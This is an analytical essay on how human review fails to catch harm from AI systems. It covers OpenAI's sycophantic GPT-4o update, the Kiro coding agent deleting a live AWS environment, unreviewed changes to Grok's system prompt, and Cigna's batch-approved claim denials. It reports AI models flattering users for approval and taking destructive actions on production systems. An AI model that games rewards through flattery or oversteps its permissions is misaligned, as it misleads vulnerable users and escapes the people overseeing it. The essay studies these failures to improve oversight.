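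The report was wrong because an analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo. The military called off the operation once officials discovered the error. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one of CNN's sources, who called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war". CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

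If the account is accurate, the military's review was slower than Kenwood's. Kenwood's safety staff identified the error in two minutes. Military officials discovered theirs only shortly before the planned interception, according to Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*. By then, the false report had spread through the military and prompted an operation. But the correction reached people who could still call off the operation, and they did.

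The kind of action may partly explain the difference. Boarding a foreign ship takes preparation and orders from above, so there is time for a correction and there are superiors who can act on it. A patrol car can reach a school six minutes after a phone call. The military may also have been lucky. CNN's sources did not say what the ship was really carrying, and it is not publicly known whether a required check exposed the error or somebody happened to question the report in time.

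## Expert doubts that could not block a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. At Kenwood, a phone call bypassed the safety staff's cancellation, which was supposed to be final. OpenAI did consider its testers' doubts, but weighed them against good user metrics and released the update anyway.

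### What each check could block

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes how the company reviewed new versions at the time. Offline evaluations scored the model on prepared questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to it, in "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests might miss. Safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model, but also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

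OpenAI describes only safety evaluations as able to block a launch, and not all of them. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

| Check | What it examined | Could block a launch, by OpenAI's account | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ability, personality, usefulness | No | Generally good |
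| Vibe checks | Behaviour in conversation | No | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users | Yes | No blocking problem reported |
| Small A/B tests | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | No | Users seemed to like it |

The order of the checks may have mattered too. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. In their account, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did its vibe check after the A/B tests. If that order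 is right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already done best with users.

### How a thumbs-up reward can produce flattery

A sycophantic model seeks a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, prohibited this. The April update flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

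OpenAI traces the problem to the last stage of training, called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

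An example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the score is a weighted average of the primary signal and user approval. A frank answer gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.) If approval counts for 20% of the score, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Once approval counts for more than a third, training pushes the model towards flattery.

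### The launch and the rollback

Before the launch, OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as it later put it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

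The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

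Restoring an earlier model doesn't undo the conversations people have already had. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Nobody knows how much harm the update did in the few days it was live. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But the conversations they describe continued through the spring and summer of 2025, so most of this harm can't be attributed to the update.

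If the testers had blocked HH, users would have been spared the worst version but would still have had a sycophantic one. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

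### Why the testers' judgement carried little weight

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team objected to HH's gushing praise of users and its tendency to prolong conversations. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result, which would help explain why it had so little effect.

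If the team did name the problem, OpenAI could have tested for it before deciding. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law's brief lists public test sets. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had such tests, but also questions what they would have shown. Still, a bad score would have given the testers a number to set against the A/B results.

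The expert testers had only an impression that the model was "slightly off", and the release process had no defined way of acting on it. OpenAI's account gives no threshold for failing a vibe check, such as how many testers must object or how strongly, whereas a safety evaluation has a standard that a model can fail to meet.

The testers also had no one who could halt the launch on their behalf, as far as the published accounts show. Someone at OpenAI must have been able to stop it, since the company says it made a decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries say who made the final choice. Georgetown Law listed this among its open questions three months later. Turley's product team had made the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT an important measure of success, and HH did well on it.

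OpenAI also had no agreed rule for what to do when the testers' judgement conflicted with the metrics. It described the choice as whether to withhold the update despite good results, which suggests that launching was the default and that the testers had to justify a delay. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison said he thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks.

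The A/B results were weaker evidence than they looked because they included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just started using as a reward. A model trained to win approval should do well in a test of approval, whether or not it has improved. The vibe check was less exposed to this problem because the testers were comparing the model with the Model Spec. The favourable A/B results therefore gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss this doubt, although they might have been good evidence against a different one, such as a worry that users would find the model confusing.

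### The cost of acting on every doubt

OpenAI's decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks now. People often feel uneasy about a new model just because it is unfamiliar. A small group of designers can also mistake their own taste for quality, and as OpenAI noted, no single default personality can suit 500 million people. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and warned staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

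False alarms could be common even if the testers are good. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 6 faulty ones and 18 sound ones. A company that blocked all 24 would lose three sound updates for each faulty one it stopped. It would also lose any improvements in the updates it blocked. The April update, for example, was also meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

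But under the same assumptions, an objection raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 25%. Good A/B results should lower that chance only if faulty updates tend to do worse in A/B tests, and a sycophantic update may do better. A 25% chance seems too low to justify abandoning an update but high enough to justify spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz treats this as the minimum, because a company that doesn't know why its experts are uneasy isn't ready to launch. He would also give the testers a collective veto, so that the people who want to launch have to persuade them.

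The right policy depends heavily on the testers' record, which OpenAI has not published. The percentages above are assumptions, and one famous case in which the testers were right is little evidence of how often they are wrong. If they objected to nearly every update, their unease about HH should have counted for very little. OpenAI could measure that record by logging each objection before launch and checking later whether the problem was real.

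### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch. It also committed to blocking launches when "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" indicate behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good. Other promised changes included an opt-in early testing phase, more weight for spot checks, and better explanations of each update.

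The commitment on qualitative signals addresses the mistake directly because it lets a vibe check stop a launch. Mowshowitz called it "at least a form of" the veto he wanted. But it doesn't specify who decides or how strong a signal must be. The company could hear the same doubts, judge them too weak and launch again without breaking its promise.

OpenAI now measures sycophancy, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August. The card reports a score of 0.052 for GPT-5's main model against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, they may partly show that the model had learned to score well, much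 as HH had learned to satisfy users.

OpenAI has continued to measure the safety of its updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of August 2025 with an October update and adds new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance. A year later, *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gave safety results for another ChatGPT update, including results on mental health and, for the first time, from dedicated tests for users under 18. Publishing such results for a routine update fits the company's promise to stop treating any launch as small.

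It is much less clear whether testers can now block a launch. There is no known public example of OpenAI holding back an update because its experts were uneasy, although a blocked launch would not ordinarily become public. Georgetown Law reviewed the promises in July 2025 and noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available long after it had a less sycophantic replacement. The company had meant to retire the model when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but did not withdraw it from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy at that point. Some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o, and keeping it did not break a promise about new launches, but the delay shows that a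 bad sycophancy score was not enough by itself to make OpenAI withdraw a popular model.

Two reorganisations changed whom the reviewers answer to. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) reports that the team of about 14 researchers now answers to the head of a larger group that refines models after their initial training. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety in mid-2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics countered that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product.

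Chen's argument is partly persuasive in the GPT-4o case. If Model Behavior had influenced the choice of reward signals, it might have prevented the problem months before any vibe check. But a team that helps to build a model and reports to the person responsible for it is in a worse position to object at the end. Early influence also would not have helped much in April 2025 if the problem only appeared once OpenAI combined the changes, as the company's own assessment suggests.

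### What the 2026 dismissals show about dissent

The GPT-4o testers did at least voice their doubts. In October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a dispute broke out over whether its staff still felt free to do so.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not disclosed the details.

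The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and he responded that talking to METR was his job. Wang's stated offence was accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

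The public evidence does not show who is right, and the dispute was not about whether to launch a product. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues recall that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. Even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, employees who don't know them may avoid things that are still allowed, such as taking a concern to an outside evaluator. The researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. That is plausible, but the researchers are a party to the dispute, and nobody has published an independent measure of the effect.

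In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also credit OpenAI with an open culture in which, until the dismissals, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". The GPT-4o testers seem to have had that freedom in 2025, and the update still went out. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to reaffirm that culture and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clearer rules would make it safer to raise a doubt but would not oblige anyone to delay a launch because of it.

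## Production changes made without a second reviewer at Amazon and xAI

In December 2025 an AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, deleted and rebuilt the environment behind a customer tool. The tool reportedly stopped working for 13 hours. The engineer running the agent had not needed a colleague's approval. Unlike OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which testers had tried before its release, this change went live without a second person's review, as did several others at Amazon and at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok.

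### The Cost Explorer interruption

The agent, Kiro, writes code and can change running systems on an engineer's behalf. The tool, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times revealed the incident in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the change as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building infrastructure from a template.

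Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February, which GeekWire found unusually pointed. In it, Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed a misconfigured role, a set of permissions wider than it should have been. The table compares that account, and Amazon's statements to reporters, with what the newspaper's sources said.

| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working | A customer-facing cost-management system | Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China |
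| For how long | 13 hours | A "brief" interruption |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | AI involvement was "a coincidence" |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act, and nobody else had to approve | User error: the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Second incident | An outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |
| Remedy | Peer review and staff training | Safeguards including "mandatory peer review for production access" |

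Both sides agree that the interruption happened, that an AI tool was involved, that the engineer had too much access and that AWS added peer review afterwards. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't dispute the deletion or the 13 hours. They mainly disagree over whether to call the cause AI or user error, and both can be true when an engineer gives an agent too much access.

The facts of the second incident are less clear. Amazon first told the Financial Times that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and AWS told The Decoder that it had added safeguards after "these events", in the plural. In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the second incident affected an internal system. But a senior AWS employee had told the newspaper of "at least two production outages", which were "small but entirely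 foreseeable". Amazon has better grounds for saying that the December incident did little damage, since it reported that no customer had enquired about the interruption and that core services such as computing and storage kept running.

### How a broad role removes the second approval

The Financial Times' sources say AWS would normally have required a second person to approve a change like this one. That rule only prevents unreviewed changes if the system enforces it, because an engineer whose role allows direct changes to production (the live systems that customers use) can make them without asking anyone. Amazon says the engineer's role was broader than expected, and the newspaper reports that no second approval was needed. The simplest explanation is that the misconfigured role let the engineer work without the usual approval, although Amazon has not published the postmortem that could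 confirm this.

The Decoder reports that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The agent, Kiro, could therefore do anything the engineer could do alone, including deleting the environment.

The only remaining check was Kiro's own permission prompt. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it takes any action, but users can configure which actions it takes without approval. It is not publicly known whether Kiro requested authorisation before the deletion. Either the engineer approved a plan to delete a live environment, or the engineer had configured Kiro not to ask and nobody saw the plan in time. In both cases, the only possible reviewer was the engineer who had given Kiro the task and controlled the setting, so a prompt could make that engineer pause but could not replace a colleague's approval.

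Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and the engineer's permissions did allow deleting the environment by hand. But an agent may use an excessive permission more readily than a person would. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a team carries out 200 tasks a week with a role that is too broad. If engineers working by hand chose a destructive route once in 100,000 tasks, the team could expect an outage about once in ten years. If an agent did so once in 5,000 tasks, the team could expect one about every six months. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the figures behind that statement.

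In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, explains that an agent asked to upgrade a database can persist in trying to delete and recreate it, even without malicious input. Brandwine did not name the Cost Explorer incident, but its resemblance to the behaviour he described makes it harder to accept that AI involvement was a coincidence.

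The value of AWS's remedy depends on what "mandatory peer review for production access" means. If a colleague must approve each change, that colleague would see a plan to delete the environment and would probably object. If the colleague approves only the engineer's access to production, any agent the engineer then starts inherits that access, and nobody reviews what the agent does. Amazon's statements fit either reading. Stricter least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task requires, could have prevented the deletion even without a reviewer.

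### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. AWS was not involved. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider's reporting of internal documents, describes two of them. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon counted about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents named Amazon's AI assistant, Q, as one of the triggers. On 5 March Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process. That outage lasted about six hours and stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices.

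The 5 March change seems to have had no second reviewer. OpenClawAI, a blog about AI agents, quotes an internal finding that a "single authorized operator" could make such a change with no guardrails. The blog is a weak source, but the quoted finding is consistent with Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of a series of incidents dating back to the third quarter of 2025.

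On 11 March Amazon published another correction of the Financial Times, saying that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". This was presumably the 2 March incident, since the internal documents connected that one to Q. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

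Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, was unimpressed by this defence, and it does seem to merge two causes. The AI tool's bad advice started the problem, which became large because nothing limited the damage one engineer's mistake could do. The incident also shows that having a person between the AI and the live system is not enough, since the engineer could have rejected the advice but followed it. A second engineer who checked the change against the same outdated wiki might have done no better. To catch the error, they would have needed to know that the page was out of date, or to test the change outside the live system first.

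If Amazon's count is right, AI had no part in the 5 March outage, when Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders as in the 2 March outage. A rule that covered only AI-assisted changes would therefore have missed the change that did the most damage. Enforcing the existing approval process for every change to critical systems could have covered both.

### Whether Amazon required senior engineers to sign off

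Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's retail technology, asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting on 10 March to discuss the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault could do widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, who cites the Financial Times, someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions of the note.

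According to the newspaper, Treadwell also wrote in the note that engineers below senior level "require more senior engineers to sign off" changes they make with AI. It is unclear from the wording whether this was a new rule, but The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and the headline of Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) both presented it as new.

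Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In a correction on 11 March, the company said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, still presents the senior reviews as fact.

Amazon does seem to have tightened approvals in another way. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review their work, record each change in an internal approval tool and use automation that enforces the company's reliability rules. Treadwell called these "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the retail business.

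The reset may explain part of the contradiction. It covered changes to critical systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI to write them. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny a new requirement "for engineers working with AI tools" while adding approvals for everyone who worked on those systems. The reset doesn't explain the briefing note's sentence about senior sign-off, which may have described a plan that Amazon dropped or a practice in only some teams.

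It is therefore uncertain whether the sign-off rule ever took effect or, if it did, whether it lasted. The reset was temporary and, if it began with the meeting on 10 March, was due to end around 8 June. It is not publicly known whether Amazon extended it, replaced it or let it lapse.

The best later clue is an internal memo that Amazon made public in October 2026. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) introduces it as part of a new guideline on what the company expects of its software engineers. The memo urges engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible. It doesn't define good AI practice, because any definition "will likely look antiquated by this time next year". Leaders who think this way seem unlikely to favour a permanent rule that singles out AI-assisted changes. But companies don't normally put deployment rules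 in a guideline on engineers' roles, so the memo is weak evidence about what engineers must do before a change goes live.

### Brandwine's case against routine approval

In June 2026, about when the reset was due to end, Brandwine told The Register that Amazon was "not huge fans of human-in-the-loop", the common term for having a person approve an AI system's actions before it takes them (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He predicted that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

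Brandwine bases this on the normalisation of deviance, in which shortcuts gradually become normal while nothing goes wrong. New staff in an emergency department respond immediately to every alarm. Most of the alarms are false, so over months the staff respond more slowly and then stop responding, until they miss a real one. Brandwine says the same has happened among firefighters and Army pilots, whose mistakes can kill.

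The argument applies both to nominal review, when people stop reading what they approve, and to bypassed review, when they stop submitting changes. The 5 March change at Amazon bypassed the approval process. If engineers had skipped the process many times before without trouble, that would be a clear case of normalised deviance. The reports of bypassed authorisation since 2025 suggest such a pattern, but they don't show how often it happened or why.

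Brandwine gave no figures from Amazon, and the hospital comparison fits some reviews better than others. An agent's permission prompts resemble the alarms, since they arrive constantly and nearly all are harmless. A colleague reviewing a substantial code change usually finds something to question or improve, so careful reading is useful more often and may last longer. Amazon also sells AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to prefer controls that don't slow them down, though Brandwine could still be right about people.

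As an alternative, Brandwine proposes several layers of limits, The Next Web reports. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum level of privilege, and software generates narrower permissions for each task. None of these is foolproof. Brandwine has also had "dramatically better results" from telling an agent why it must not do something, for instance because it would disrupt production. This may make a destructive attempt less likely, but an instruction cannot block one.

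Brandwine also wants "accountability end to end", in which the person who deployed an agent remains responsible for any outage it causes, and each agent has its own identity in the logs. Engineers who expect to answer for an agent may deploy it more carefully. Once the agent is running, though, accountability does not stop a deletion and mostly determines who has to explain it afterwards. IBM, which has called for human accountability at every stage of AI development, warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Holding the deployer responsible could do the same if the company gave that engineer a powerful agent and a misconfigured role.

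### Reconciling the sign-off rule with Brandwine's argument

Brandwine told The Register that companies should use approvals "judiciously, where you absolutely need it", and not at high velocity. Requiring senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change would be hard to reconcile with that advice, particularly at a company that wants all its engineers to use AI every day, because the requirement would soon cover almost everything they write.

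Suppose a department makes 400 AI-assisted changes a week and its senior engineers can spend 40 hours a week reviewing them. If they must sign off every change, they have six minutes for each, which may be enough for a typo but far too little for a change to the checkout system. If only 5% of the changes could cause a wide outage and they review just those 20, they have two hours for each. Naito described the same constraint for any reviewer with limited time.

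Job cuts tighten this constraint. Amazon eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Quinn points out that mandatory peer review relies on the people the company has been laying off. Engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, although Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

The reported reset is much closer to Brandwine's position than a blanket rule would be, because it concentrated reviews on the 335 systems where a mistake would do the most harm. Treadwell also presented it as a temporary measure while Amazon invested in "both deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning fixed rules and AI-based checks. The two executives could therefore be describing different stages of the same plan, in which people review more changes until better automatic limits are ready. Requiring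 two reviewers for every change to those systems might still create a lot of work, and if the queue had grown too long, engineers would have had a strong reason to look for shortcuts.

Selective review also depends on recognising dangerous changes beforehand. Software can easily flag a command that deletes a live environment, but it is less able to flag a small configuration change that looks harmless and can stop orders across a continent. If a company selected too few changes for review, it would miss one like the change behind the 5 March incident. If it selected too many, reviewers would again have only six minutes for each.

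Brandwine's argument is also a weak reason to skip a second reviewer for an action like Kiro's. Brandwine explains why a person who approves an agent's steps all day stops paying attention, but deleting a production environment should be rare enough that a colleague asked to approve it would pay attention.

### The unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt

At least twice in 2025, xAI employees changed Grok's system prompt without review. Grok is a public chatbot that answers questions on the social network X, and the system prompt is the set of instructions xAI writes for it. Changing a few lines of this prompt can alter Grok's answers to everyone at once.

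In February users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The company removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

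It happened again three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the statement xAI posted the next day: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." The company did not disclose who made the change.

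The statement confirms that xAI required prompts to be reviewed, but that an unreviewed prompt could still go live. In February, Babuschkin had attributed the problem to one employee's unfamiliarity with the company's culture, but a better grasp of that culture would not have stopped anyone willing to bypass the review.

xAI promised three fixes in May. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Only the added checks could stop a bad prompt before users see its effects. Publishing prompts lets outsiders find a problem sooner, as they did in February, and a monitoring team can shorten the time that it lasts. Both are useful, but they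 begin after the change is live. The full statement in VentureBeat presents publication mainly as a way to strengthen the public's trust in Grok.

xAI did publish the prompts, but controversy over them continued. In July 2025 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the company had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI also reversed prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, according to The Decoder (2025).

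It is not publicly known whether xAI had its new checks in place by July. If it did, somebody presumably approved the July instruction, and either failed to prevent the complaints or did not see them as a problem. A second reviewer is most useful against a change the company would not want, such as the one in February, where reading the instruction was enough to see what was wrong with it. The effects of telling a chatbot to distrust the media are much harder to predict from the text. To judge the July change properly, a reviewer would have needed to see how Grok answered a range of questions under the new prompt before it went live.

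## Batch sign-offs at Cigna, and what the law counts as human review

The changes at Amazon and xAI went live without a second person's approval. At Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, a doctor signed off every denial proposed by a system called PxDx. Internal records show that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one. A federal court in California is now considering whether that amounts to a doctor's decision, and lawmakers in Europe and several US states have been writing their own laws on the question.

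### How PxDx sent denials to doctors

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described the system in March 2023 after reviewing company documents with The Capitol Forum and interviewing former Cigna staff. Normally, a nurse screens a doubtful claim, and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Former executives said processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a minor test was often cheaper than questioning it.

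Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, solved this problem by having his team list the diagnoses that justified each of a number of tests and procedures. PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis". After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and software looks for the pair on the list. If the pair is there, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the software marks the claim for denial and puts it in a queue for a medical director, who signs off the queue in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ...".

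In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the patient's file. In a company presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the list would let them turn down 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. If an ordinary review really cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing those claims that way would have cost more than denying them saved, so the plan depended on the doctor's review being much cheaper.

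Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna said was not medically necessary. His doctor had suspected a deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently looked at the records and still got it wrong, so more time for the first one might not have helped.

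### What 1.2 seconds allows

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, the reviews took about 100 hours, less than a third of the roughly 350 hours a full-time doctor works in two months. At two minutes each, they would have taken about 10,000 hours and needed about 29 full-time doctors.

Very few of the claims could have received a careful review, even if the doctors spent less time than average on the rest. Spending two minutes each on just 1% of the claims, or 3,000, would have used up the whole 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. That would take about 40 hours at the average pace, but more than 4,000 hours at two minutes a claim.

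Two minutes is an arbitrary standard. It is enough to compare the codes and glance at a patient's notes, but probably too little for a difficult case. Cigna could also have afforded it. Assuming a doctor costs $150 an hour, two minutes would cost $5, while Cigna expected to save $135 on each nerve test. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna would have needed those directors, but they would have cost a small fraction of the savings.

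In the terms of the payments example, reach was complete, because every denial went to a doctor before it took effect. The stopping rate may have been high too, since a doctor could presumably decline to sign. But the catch rate was probably close to zero, because a doctor who never opens the file can recognise a wrongful denial only if the error is apparent from the codes. Nobody has published the share of the denials that were wrong. Many may have been right, in which case better review would have changed little for those patients.

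A denial can be reversed on appeal, unlike a bank transfer to a forger. But Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand whether they were right or wrong.

### Cigna's defence of the system

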